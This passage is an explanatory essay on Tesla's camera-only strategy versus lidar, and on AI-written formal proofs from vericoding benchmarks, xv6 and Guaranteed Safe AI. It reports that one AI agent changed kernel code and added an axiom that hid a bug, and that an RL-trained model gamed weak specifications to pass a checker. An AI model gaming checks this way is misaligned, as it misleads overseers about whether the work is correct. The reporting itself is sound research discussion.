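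A company that plans to use lidar is betting that its price will fall and, unless it takes precautions, on one supplier and one variant of the technology. Volvo could have been right about the price and still had no lidars to fit when Luminar ran out of money. Cheaper pulsed lidar threatened Mobileye's continuous-wave lidar even if the engineering went well. Luminar's own variant did not get cheaper as the company needed it to, and its main customer did not keep buying.

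Suppose a carmaker puts the chance that lidar gets cheap enough at 90%, the chance that its supplier survives and delivers at 70%, and the chance that the supplier's variant stays competitive at 80%. If these risks are independent, the plan has about a 50% chance of working. Adding an equally reliable second supplier of the same variant raises that to about 66%. If the second supplier uses a different variant with the same chance of staying competitive, the figure is about 73%. The real gains would be smaller, because a price war can ruin several suppliers at once.

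Waymo reduced its dependence on outside suppliers by designing its own lidar, which few carmakers can afford to do. Most can buy from two suppliers instead, and 董 reports that Chinese carmakers increasingly do. Carmakers that do this have to make sure the car can take either supplier's lidar before they settle its design.

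## Camera-only driving and its later costs

Tesla didn't fit lidar, so it avoided the risk of losing money when a lidar supplier failed, but its own bet also depended on a forecast. It expected its software to improve enough for cars with only cameras to drive themselves, and it sold millions of cars before it knew whether that would happen.

### The case for cameras

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, argued in April 2019 that people drive with their eyes and a brain, not with lasers. Miller recounts that Karpathy also said roads, signs and traffic lights are designed for people who can see, so a driverless car must interpret images well whatever other sensors it carries. Once a car does this well enough, Karpathy argued, lidar adds little. He also thought lidar gives developers a false sense of progress because it lets them put off the hard work on vision.

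Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, likes to say that the best part is no part, because it costs nothing and can't go wrong. He also argues that sensors can contradict each other and confuse the software, according to a machine-written article, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (roughly, "Is the lack of radar to blame for FSD's low-visibility crashes?") (试驾备忘录, 2026).

Cameras are cheap enough to put in every car, so Tesla's customers pay for the fleet that gathers its training data. A robotaxi company has to buy its own test cars and pay a trained driver to sit in each one. Tesla's engineers can look for situations the software handles badly, collect similar examples from customers' cars, retrain the network and send it back to the fleet. A modest safety improvement in four million cars could also prevent more crashes than a large one in a few thousand robotaxis.

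Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a report by the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In 2022 Tesla dropped its ultrasonic sensors, which use sound to measure short distances. Miller writes that Tesla quietly brought back a better radar in late 2023, but NHTSA describes Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance software, as relying only on cameras. The accounts may differ because, according to 试驾备忘录, Tesla fitted its own radar to some Model S and Model X cars and later decided against using it.

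In 2019 Musk forecast that over a million Teslas would have complete self-driving features by the middle of 2020. Drivers must still supervise FSD. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that in October 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, expected unsupervised driving to reach customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027. That would be about seven years later than Musk forecast.

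### From cheap sensors to one large network

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks people arguing about lidar miss the more important choice. He explains in *To Lidar or Not To Lidar* how a company's choice of sensors can push it towards a particular kind of software.

A company that wants a huge fleet has to use cheap sensors to make a profit on each car. The fleet collects an enormous amount of data, but each mile is less informative than one from a car with better sensors. People can't label all those images by hand. Programs can label them automatically, but they will miss unusual objects that the driving software also fails to recognise.

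The company can avoid labelling by training a single network, like Tesla's. The network gets a higher score when it does what a human driver did in the same situation, so nobody has to mark which shapes are pedestrians. This is called *end-to-end* learning, and it works well in situations that are common in the training data.

When one network handles both perception and driving, engineers can't measure how often it misses a pedestrian and correct that alone, as they could with a separate perception network. They need far more driving to train and check it. Tesla also wants FSD to work everywhere, so it must handle more rare situations than a robotaxi that stays within one city.

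Rare situations matter because human driving results in only about one death per 100 million miles. Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once every million miles and the software handles it well 99% of the time. If the other 1% of cases are fatal, that situation alone will cause as many deaths per mile as human drivers do in all situations combined.

A company with a small fleet can afford better sensors. It also has fewer miles of data, so it can pay people to label them, and its engineers can correct a specific mistake by adding a rule in ordinary code.

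Some companies have resisted the pressure Koopman describes. Miller reports that Waymo now trains its perception and planning networks together, end to end, but keeps them separate. Wayve, a British company, uses end-to-end learning but is willing to add radar. Koopman also mentions Waabi, which plans to get most of its miles from a simulator. A simulator helps only if it generates the rare situations that matter.

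The choice is still hard to reverse. Tesla's billions of miles of camera data contain no lidar measurements, so if it added lidar, it would have to collect new data and retrain its network. The sensors would probably be a small part of the cost of switching.

### Crashes in poor visibility

When Tesla removed radar, it introduced software to detect when the cameras couldn't see properly. NHTSA began investigating this software in October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. By March 2026 it had found nine such crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

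The alleged defect is that FSD failed to detect that its cameras were impaired and warn the driver in time. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD warned the driver only immediately before impact, or not at all. This is more serious than poor visibility alone, because a driver who knows the cameras are impaired can take over.

Tesla began working on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data eliminated the glare problem, but as of March 2026 NHTSA didn't know which cars had it.

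NHTSA moved the case to an *engineering analysis* in March 2026, the more detailed stage of an investigation, which can lead to a recall. According to 试驾备忘录, which still treated the case as open on 5 December 2026, the investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million.

In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 12 August to answer 24 sets of questions. One set concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using only cameras. The title is suggestive, but the document isn't public. NHTSA also wants to know why, in 2024, Tesla changed its degraded-visibility warning from red to yellow and removed the chime.

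Nine crashes are too few to estimate how dangerous FSD is in fog or glare, especially without knowing how far it drove in those conditions. NHTSA also suspects that its count is missing some crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data kept the company from identifying them consistently.

The cost to Tesla depends on the remedy. Tesla can cheaply send a software update to 3.2 million cars. If the cars turned out to need another sensor, even $500 a car would come to $1.6 billion, and Tesla would also have to adapt its software.

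### Millions of cars with too little memory

For years, Tesla told buyers that their cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves one day. Some buyers paid as much as $15,000 for Full Self-Driving (FSD) on that basis. In April 2026, Musk said that cars with Hardware 3, the computer Tesla used from 2019 until about 2023, could not drive unsupervised because the computer moves data in and out of memory too slowly.

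Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* puts the number of affected cars at 3.5 million, while other estimates are closer to 4 million. Gordon Johnson, an analyst at GLJ Research, estimates that retrofitting one million of them at $3,000–5,000 each would cost $3–5 billion. Retrofitting all 3.5 million at that price would cost $10.5–17.5 billion, but many owners never bought FSD and may have no claim to an upgrade.

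Tesla has offered owners a discount on a new car if they trade in their old one, or a retrofit with a new computer and cameras, but it has set no date or price for the retrofit. Meanwhile, it is sending older cars a reduced version of FSD called v14 Lite. Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* reports that Musk said in July that Tesla would rather wait for its next computer, which might go into production around the middle of 2027. Musk had earlier suggested building small factories for the retrofits, because Tesla's service centres would be too slow. At the October earnings call, Tesla skipped a popular shareholder question about free upgrades.

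Independent engineers have at least shown that the work is possible. 新浪汽车's *HW3老车主体验满血FSD有戏了* (2026) (roughly, "Hope for full FSD on older Hardware 3 cars") describes a 2022 Model 3 that a team converted to Hardware 4. They had to replace the computer and every camera, but used adapters to keep the existing camera cables. Only the first camera was working when they announced the conversion, and one enthusiast's car is weak evidence of what it would cost to convert millions.

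Tesla had previously said that self-driving needed more computing power than the company expected. TecStudio's *Musk admite falha no hardware HW3* (2026; roughly, "Musk admits a fault in Hardware 3") reports that Musk gave a new explanation at the shareholder meeting on 3 December. He said Hardware 3's effective memory speed is about an eighth of Hardware 4's, when Tesla's engineers had expected a third. He blamed a component from another company but didn't name the company or say when Tesla discovered the fault. He again offered no plan for the owners.

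A car with lidar and the same computer might have needed an upgrade too, so this bill is not a cost of leaving out lidar. Koopman told Axios that obsolete computers will be a problem for any privately owned self-driving car. Lidar was also expensive when Tesla began selling these cars. At Velodyne's 2018 price of about $4,000, one sensor on each of 3.5 million cars would have cost $14 billion, about as much as retrofitting all of them. At $400, the price of a Hesai lidar in late 2024, the total would have been $1.4 billion. Tesla had a strong financial case for omitting lidar in 2019, but that case is much weaker now.

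Tesla's mistake was to sell a future capability before it knew what hardware that capability would need. It could have sold the same cars with driver assistance and promised nothing more. It would have earned less from Full Self-Driving in those years, but it wouldn't now owe upgrades to people who had already paid.

Camera-only driving also costs Tesla some business at night. *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Tesla extended its robotaxi service in Austin from 10 pm to 11 pm. The service had run until midnight when it opened in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. Musk said the main thing holding the service back was avoiding pets that are hard to see, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac".

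### Comparing the safety records

The published safety figures favour Waymo, but they come from different kinds of driving.

| Fleet | Who was in charge | Distance | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis | Software, with nobody at the wheel | 220 million miles | 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers |
| Customers' Teslas using FSD, 12 months to late 2025 | The customer, supervising the software | Total not given | One major collision per 2.9 million miles, compared with one per 505,000 for average US drivers |
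| Tesla robotaxis in Austin, first month | Software, with a safety monitor | About 7,000 miles | Three crashes |
| Tesla robotaxis, 22 January to 18 October 2026 | Mixed or unclear | Not given for this period | No injuries or airbag deployments, and no collisions with pedestrians or bicycles |

Electrek reports Waymo's 94% reduction in crashes without a margin of error, which depends on how many crashes the comparison includes. Suppose human drivers would have had 50 serious-injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo had three. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 82% to 99% fewer crashes. Waymo would be much safer than human drivers even at the low end.

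Deaths are harder to compare. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about two over 220 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about an 11% chance of causing none over that distance, so even Waymo's record is too short to show on its own how many deaths its cars prevent.

Tesla's figure for customers' cars implies about 83% fewer major collisions than average, but it measures FSD and a human driver together. Customers can take over when the software makes a mistake, and they may choose not to use it on difficult roads. The average US car is also older than the average Tesla and has fewer safety features. Tesla has more recently claimed a major collision rate one-ninth of the average, but that figure has the same limitations.

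The three crashes in Austin suggest a high crash rate, but the sample is too small to estimate it precisely. The 95% interval runs from one crash every 800 miles to one every 11,300. By Tesla's count, average US drivers have a minor collision about every 178,000 miles, so even the better end of the interval is about 16 times worse. Some of that difference may come from reporting, because a company may have to report a scraped bumper on a robotaxi, while an ordinary driver may tell nobody about one.

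Tesla's newer robotaxi record could be much better, but it's hard to judge without knowing the mileage. 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026) (roughly, "Tesla's shareholder meeting") reports that the service had driven 10 million driverless miles by December, while Electrek put the total at 380,000 around August. Tesla may have expanded very quickly, or the two figures may count different things, such as miles with and without a safety monitor.

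Average drivers would have a 47% chance of going 380,000 miles without a major collision. Over 10 million miles, they would have about 20 major collisions, so a record with no airbag deployments would be impressive. The period Tesla chose ended in October, so the right mileage is probably somewhere in between.

Outsiders can't easily settle this from Tesla's crash filings. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report three additional fatal US crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on, but redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about them. Crash counts also mean little without the distance driven, so NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage with and without FSD.

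### How much of the gap is due to lidar?

Even a perfect comparison of Waymo and Tesla wouldn't show how much lidar contributes, because Waymo also has radar, detailed maps, more restricted service areas and software that its engineers can test in parts. The two companies' remote help may differ too. Musk says Tesla staff remotely move the company's two-seat robotaxis, called Cybercabs, when they get stuck, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). A company with more remote staff, or staff who step in sooner, could have fewer crashes with the same sensors.

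Waymo could estimate the effect of lidar by replaying recorded drives through its software without the lidar data and counting the hazards it misses. This test would understate how well cameras can work alone, because Waymo's software has learned to use all its sensors together. For a fair comparison, Waymo would have to train a camera-only version first.

Tesla may already have better evidence about radar. It switched from cameras and radar to cameras alone while its cars were on sale, and NHTSA has asked for any tests Tesla ran in poor visibility before and after the change. If the older system detected stopped cars in fog that the newer one missed, the lack of radar would be a likely cause, although Tesla changed its software at the same time.

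Outsiders can also compare Waymo's advantage over Tesla in different lighting conditions. Lidar should help most in darkness and glare, and much less on a clear afternoon. If the advantage were just as large in good light, most of it would probably come from maps, software or the choice of routes.

### Testing the early-plateau claim

Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov says that with weak sensing, the safety curve "flattens out way too early". Each further step in reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%, takes roughly ten times as much work as the one before. Musk also talks about this "march of the nines", so they agree that the last steps are the hardest, but they disagree about whether better software can get a camera-only car through them.

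The physical argument for a plateau is good. If a child on an unlit street leaves no usable trace in the camera image, better software can't detect the child from that image. Dolgov showed children chasing dogs across a dark street and people climbing over a barrier onto a road at night, all clear in the lidar data. Another Waymo had a branch stuck on a sensor and used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. But Dolgov chose these examples, and they don't show how often such situations happen or whether a careful camera-only car would have crashed.

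Tesla's experience is consistent with a plateau but doesn't prove one. By Tesla's own analysis, its update would probably not have helped in six of the nine crashes, and after fifteen months its Austin service still closed earlier than it had on its first day. Either unfinished software or caution about running cars without monitors could explain both.

Tesla says that FSD v15, which it began releasing on 21 November 2026, handles key safety situations 25 times better than the previous version, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) (roughly, "Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting explained"). Even if that's accurate, progress could still plateau. Suppose a camera-only car makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles, 99 of which better software could prevent and one of which is due to something the cameras can't detect. A 25-fold improvement in the software reduces the total to about 5,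 a second reduces it to about 1.2, and a third to about 1.0. After the first release, the company would have good reason to think that progress was continuing.

A camera-only car can also avoid some crashes by slowing down or stopping when it can't see far enough. Its weakness would then cause slow or cancelled trips instead of injuries. Waymo's cars have limits too, and Miller describes one that pulled over in dense fog in San Francisco. A fair test therefore has to include how often each service is unavailable as well as how often its cars crash.

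Tesla could refute Dolgov's claim with a large camera-only fleet that drives unsupervised at all hours, has about as few serious crashes as Waymo, and doesn't stop much more often in bad weather. It would need to report results in darkness, glare and dust separately, because an average dominated by millions of easy daytime miles could obscure that the system had stopped improving in those conditions.

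Tesla would need about 15 million miles without a major collision to show with 95% confidence that its cars have at least 90% fewer of them than average drivers. Crashes that cause serious injuries are rarer. If average drivers have one every 4.4 million miles, as in the example of 50 crashes over Waymo's 220 million miles, Tesla would need about 132 million miles without one to show the same reduction.

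Tesla has 1.7 million paying users of its driver-assistance software. If 100,000 of them each drove 30 miles a day without supervising it, they would cover 132 million miles in 44 days. A huge fleet can accumulate miles quickly, but if Dolgov is right, the evidence for his view would come from crashes involving customers and the people around them.

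## Formal verification and the falling cost of proof

A camera-only car has to drive millions of miles before anyone can tell how safe it is. For some software, a developer can replace that kind of evidence with a mathematical proof that covers every possible input. Such proofs used to cost so much that very few companies bought them. AI systems can now write many of them, but a provable design has other costs, which have fallen much less.

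### A very small verified program

In one example from *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) have AI models write a program that adds two binary numbers. Each number is a list of 0s and 1s starting with the ones digit, so [1, 1] is 3 and [0, 0, 1] is 4.

The specification first defines the value of a list. An empty list is worth 0, and any other list is worth its first digit plus twice the value of the rest. Given two lists of 0s and 1s, the program must return a list of 0s and 1s whose value is the sum of the two input values, but the specification doesn't describe how to add.

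The code can use the addition method children learn at school. At each position it adds the two digits, x and y, and the carry, c, to get s. It writes 1 if s is odd and 0 if s is even, and it carries 1 to the next position if s is 2 or 3. It treats missing digits as 0, and when both lists run out it writes the final carry.

The proof has to show that, for any lists a and b and any carry c:

value(result) = value(a) + value(b) + c

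If both lists are empty, the program writes only c, so the claim is true. Otherwise, call the digit it writes r, the new carry k, and the remaining digits a′ and b′. Then r + 2k = x + y + c. If the claim is true for the shorter lists, it follows that:

value(result) = r + 2 × (value(a′) + value(b′) + k)
= (x + 2 × value(a′)) + (y + 2 × value(b′)) + c
= value(a) + value(b) + c

The lists get shorter at each step until both are empty, so the claim is true for lists of any length. Testing can't show this, because two 64-bit inputs alone have about 3 × 10^38 possible combinations.

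The last part is the checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. It rejects a wrong step whether an expert wrote the proof or a language model guessed it. Finding a proof can take months, but checking one is routine, so an unreliable model can still be very useful if it can make many attempts.

People still have to decide what to prove. If someone omits the requirement about the sum, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy the specification, and the checker will accept the proof. People also have to look at what a proof assumes. Lean, a widely used language for proofs, lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step or declare a difficult step to be an axiom. Software can search for both, but somebody has to decide which assumptions are acceptable.

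### What proofs used to cost

seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, is the best-known example of how much work proof used to take. A kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another, so a mistake in it can undermine everything else on the computer. According to the seL4 team's figures, cited by Donaldson (2026), the kernel has 8,700 lines of C code and about 165,000 lines of proof that the code meets its specification, or about 19 lines of proof for each line of code. CompCert, a verified compiler, needed about 32,000 lines of proof for 6,000 lines of compiler.

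Larger systems are disproportionately expensive to verify. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large projects which suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves, so a statement twice as long would need a proof four times as long.

The developer also has to pay again whenever the code changes. When the seL4 team added one new mechanism to the kernel, updating the proofs took about a person-year. If an expert costs $200,000 a year, re-verifying that one change cost $200,000, and most commercial software changes every week. Tools that automate more of the proof have a different maintenance problem. Amazon found that code its tools had already verified could fail verification after small, seemingly unrelated edits.

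Most developers therefore had good reason not to choose a provable design. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, notes that verification mainly protects a narrow set of components, such as kernels, compilers and cryptography. Even in February 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* described proof work on projects like seL4 as still largely human-driven.

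### How quickly AI got better at proofs

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues tested nine AI models on *vericoding*, their term for writing both code and its proof from a specification. They used three languages. Dafny and Verus (which works with Rust programs) pass routine steps to an automatic solver, while Lean usually requires its author to spell out more of the argument.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
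|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

The last column gives the headline results, but a company using only one model would have done no better than the middle column. Some of the successes also meant little. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of solved tasks, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations from the original language.

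The Lean scores soon looked out of date, mostly because researchers changed how they used the models. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reran 423 of the Lean tasks. Under roughly the original rules, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, barely more than GPT-5's 22.5%. Yao then let GPT-5.4 reason before answering, search a library of existing theorems and build on its failed attempts. With these changes, it solved 60.3% of the tasks with up to ten calls and 95.0% with up to 50.

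The ten-call run cost about $65 at list prices and solved 255 tasks, or 26 cents per solved task. This figure assumes the model can reread its earlier work for free. Yao estimates that the real charges would add about 50% to the cost of input. The tasks are short exercises, and the price doesn't include writing their specifications.

Feedback from the checker made a similar difference in Dafny. *AxDafny* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 54.6% of the time on an older set of tasks with a single attempt, and 88.9% when it could revise its work repeatedly.

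Newer models also do better than older ones under identical rules. Li and Wang (2026), in *AutoSpec*, gave eight AI systems 159 existing Rust programs with human-written specifications and asked for proofs in Lean. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, proved 3.8% of the programs, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0%. Opus 5.5 proved only half of the larger programs, which averaged 289 lines.

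Better instructions can also reduce the cost. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the cheapest models in the test, initially proved 17 programs. Li and Wang then gave it a general guide to the proof library, with useful facts and templates but no solutions, and its total rose to 51. It still couldn't prove any of the 34 programs that work with graphs (networks of linked points).

The most demanding test of proof-writing alone involved Iris, a mathematical framework for reasoning about programs that run at the same time and share memory. A single proof in Iris can take an expert days. For *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas, or intermediate results, in Iris's four core parts. Claude Opus 4.7 re-proved every lemma without expert help. It took about five minutes per lemma on average and 4.7 hours for the hardest.

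The model had a big advantage, because Iris's designers had already worked out the definitions and a sequence of lemmas leading to the main results. Memory of the published proofs could also have helped, though Kan and colleagues found that the new proofs were different except in trivial cases. The model also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean.

### Whole systems, and what their costs leave out

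*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how two MIT researchers used AI agents to verify a complete operating-system kernel. The kernel, xv6, is a small Unix-like system for teaching, with 6,657 lines of code. They proved, for example, that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the computer can print only those words or one of a list of permitted errors. The proof covers several processors running at once, interruptions from devices and power failures. It applies to the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

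The project took 102 days, including the time to develop the proof framework, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs. The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of proof, or 190 for each line of xv6, compared with 19 for seL4. Proof length is a poor guide to cost here, because the xv6 proof covers more of the hardware and AI writes long proofs cheaply. When an agent later translated the whole project into Lean, the new version was half as long.

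Maintaining proofs also takes much less work now. Each time Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the kernel's code, an agent repaired all the affected proofs within several hours. The change that took the seL4 team a person-year may have been harder, but a developer can plan regular updates around a delay of hours.

The agents needed a lot of direction. Several times they spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the result, and the researchers had to discard the work and restart with a clearer goal. One agent, unable to prove that a function was correct, changed the kernel's code and added an axiom that hid a bug.

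*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a project that one person directed for five weeks. AI agents produced a verified compiler, other system software, a chip design and a large body of mathematics. The chip is only partly verified. In the version Hickey measured, 32% of the units that store its state came from proved designs. Hickey doesn't expect to receive a physical chip until May 2027.

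The costs that these projects report measure different things.

| Project | Reported cost | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao | $65 for 255 solved tasks | Model use at list prices | Writing the specifications, rereading earlier work |
| Kan and colleagues | 380 hours for 4,257 proofs | The model's working time | The subscription, designing Iris and stating its lemmas |
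| Hickey | 28 million output tokens and 37 hours of Hickey's time | All work in a period of just under five days | Input tokens, the earlier weeks that produced the main theorems |
| Kaashoek and Zeldovich | 102 days | The whole project, including the proof framework | The price of the AI and computers, the hours that the researchers worked |

Experts' time can be a large expense even when AI writes the proofs. If each of the two MIT researchers spent half of the 102 days on xv6, at $1,000 a day, their time cost $102,000. Both are experts in operating systems, and Hickey specializes in formal methods. A company without such people would have to hire them or accept slower progress.

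None of these figures gives a reliable estimate of the safety premium for the next project. Hickey points out that nobody can calculate a price per theorem from a flat monthly subscription. He also measured how much verification added to the cost of the work, but withdrew the result the same day because a second run changed the ratio by a factor of 52.

### The specification is still expensive

Near the end of the xv6 project, the researchers learned that one of their main theorems, which was supposed to show that files survive a crash, did not show this. It assumed that the computer restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk. The checker had correctly accepted the proof. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read all of it. They found out only when they asked whether every part of the work was finished. They have since proved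 a theorem that covers saved files.

Reading the specification carefully is a big job. The definitions behind the main xv6 theorem come to 4,627 lines, compared with 6,657 for the code it describes. The theorem also depends on an official description of the processor, which adds about 21,000 lines in the proof language. Other projects can reuse the processor description, but each needs its own statement of what the product should do.

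AI models can draft specifications, but not very reliably. In one part of *VeriContest* (2026), a set of programming-competition problems, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code 97% of the time, a correct specification 57% of the time and a valid proof 15% of the time, with one attempt at each. It completed all three steps in sequence for only 6% of the problems. More attempts should help most with the proofs, because the checker's error messages show what went wrong, while no program can detect that a specification differs from what its author intended.

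Careless specifications become more dangerous when proofs are cheap to write. Tan trained a model by rewarding it whenever its Dafny programs passed the checker, and its score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Part of this gain came from exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the model make several attempts, training raised its score from 9.7% to only 31.1%.

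Hickey's method for avoiding such mistakes begins with requirements in ordinary language, which AI agents check for gaps before anyone writes code. At the end, the agents restate the full theorem more simply and prove that the simpler version follows from it. A person who reads only the simpler version may miss part of what the agents proved, but won't overestimate it. Donaldson recommends testing specifications as well as reviewing them. All of this takes expert time, so it won't get cheaper at the same rate as computing.

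### The physical world and large neural networks

A proof about a machine is reliable only if it describes the machine accurately, and even a computer is hard to describe. The xv6 kernel had always run on a particular emulator, a program that imitates a processor. The emulator started with a memory setting on that should be off under the official standard. The kernel depended on that setting, so it could have failed on a real chip that followed the standard. The researchers found the mistake because their proof used the standard. They also found a bug in the official processor model.

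Arithmetic causes similar problems. The Rust programs that Li and Wang tested use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3. Their proofs use exact numbers instead. A proof can therefore show that a method is mathematically correct even though rounding errors make the real program give a wrong answer.

Roads are much less predictable than processors. A car travelling at v metres per second, which reacts after t seconds and brakes at a metres per second squared, stops in:

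distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, stops in about 39 metres if it brakes at 7 m/s². On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 60 metres. The developer can assume a worst case of 3 m/s² and prove that the car always leaves enough room to stop, but then it has to keep about 77 metres clear ahead, and other drivers will keep moving into the gap. The proof also assumes that the car has correctly located the next obstacle.

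A neural network usually has to detect that obstacle, and most useful properties of large networks still can't be proved. One difficulty is size. Many networks contain units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. A network with 300 such units can have up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of active and inactive units. Verification tools can rule out many combinations at once, but modern networks have far more than 300 units. Donaldson doubts that AI will fundamentally change this kind of limit, because even a very capable model can't reduce the number of states in a system.

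It's also unclear what developers should prove. They can ask for a proof of a precise property, such as that slightly changing the brightness of one picture won't change the network's answer. But that doesn't show that the network recognises pedestrians. Nobody can prove that it does, because nobody can specify exactly which arrangements of pixels contain a pedestrian. Waymo can count how often its separate perception network misses people, but that gives an error rate rather than a proof. Language models have the same problem, because nobody can precisely define a harmful answer.

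The software that runs a language model is a much better candidate for verification. Donaldson and colleagues are working to verify it in a project called Keystone. The software has a clear specification because a model's weights and the preceding text determine the calculation for the next token. A proof could show that the software does this calculation correctly and keeps one customer's data away from another's, but it would not show that the model's advice is safe.

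### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers should aim for proofs about advanced AI despite these difficulties. Their approach, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that people will accept
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a proved limit on the probability of harm, that others can check

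For example, an AI system that runs part of an electricity grid might propose switching off a line. The world model would predict the effect on the rest of the grid, the specification would set limits on voltage and blackouts, and the verifier would have to prove that the action stayed within those limits. The AI system could be an opaque network, because the operator would carry out only the actions that passed.

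Andrew Dickson, a critic of this plan, objects that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. To prove that an AI system won't help cause a pandemic, for instance, someone would need an accurate model of how new pathogens behave in human bodies, and of the people who might release them. Even with a good model, the verifier would need precise measurements of the starting conditions. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the machine in use is the one the proof describes.

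Supporters reply that a model can be useful without predicting everything, because it can account for uncertainty by giving a range of outcomes, as the cautious braking calculation does. Supporters can also choose a narrower property to prove. For example, proving that a DNA-synthesis machine never makes anything harmful requires a great deal of biology, but proving that it makes only sequences from an approved list is an ordinary software problem, and biologists can debate separately what belongs on the list.

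These replies work for machines with a limited set of actions, such as a synthesis machine or a grid controller. They are much less convincing for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because its effects depend on what those people do next. A model conservative enough to cover every reaction would probably rule out most useful answers. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest against attempts to guarantee the safety of general-purpose AI, and it does little to weaken the case for verifying particular components.

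Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has recently funded components of the larger idea. Dalrymple set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop the whole idea, including a "gatekeeper" that would check the actions of other AI systems. In May 2026 the programme invited proposals for using AI and formal methods in cybersecurity. According to Donaldson, whose Keystone project the programme funds, teams have to build security-critical software that is ready for real use and prove its key properties. Teams would use AI to write proofs faster and checkers to verify them, so they wouldn't have to trust the AI. The call doesn't require a model of the physical world.

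### Where an early commitment would have paid

Donaldson dates the big improvement in AI-written proofs to the best models of late 2025. The seL4 team published its proof in 2009. A company that chose a provable design then, expecting proof to become cheap, would have waited 16 years, and most companies can't pay a large safety premium for that long. The cost eventually fell mainly because of general progress in AI, and the number of proofs people had bought had little effect. A company couldn't have brought about that progress by ordering proofs, just as a small carmaker couldn't lower the price of lidar with its own orders.

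Early buyers of formal verification still did well when the specification was fairly stable and a single fault could do great damage, as with kernels, cryptography, compilers and software that controls access to data. They had years of protection that a later proof can't provide. That protection matters more now that AI can find weaknesses quickly. Tan cites Anthropic's report that one of its models discovered thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

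A competitor starting today can get the proof itself much more cheaply. Nobody designed xv6 for verification, and the researchers changed almost nothing in it except to fix bugs. For a program of that size, adding a proof later is now a realistic alternative to designing for verification from the start. A company that waited has mainly missed the earlier protection and whatever its rivals learned about writing specifications.

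Size limits this kind of retrofit. A system with a million lines of code is about 150 times as large as xv6, so the same team working at the same rate would need 42 years to verify it, and longer if the difficulty grows faster than the code. More agents could shorten the work but would also need more direction. Developers therefore still gain from deciding early to keep the critical part small and separate, even if they leave the proof until later. Separating it after a product has grown around it could cost far more than the proof.

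Good first candidates for formal verification at an AI developer are the sandbox that confines an agent, the code that checks the agent's permissions and the software that keeps customers' data separate. People can state precisely what each one must do, and a developer that built them as small, separate programs could soon have proofs for many of them. Ordinary applications are weaker candidates because their requirements change so often that, even with cheap proofs, the developer would keep paying people to revise the specification.

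A carmaker could verify a simple controller that limits the car's speed based on the clear distance ahead. Lidar would make that easier because it measures distance directly, so its errors are easier to bound than those of a neural network that estimates distance from images. The proof would still depend on assumptions about the brakes, the road and the sensor.

Nobody has yet written the specifications needed to prove that the perception network itself, or the general behaviour of a language model, is safe. A developer therefore can't use the falling cost of other proofs to forecast when these proofs will become affordable.

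## Checking AI systems with extra computing power

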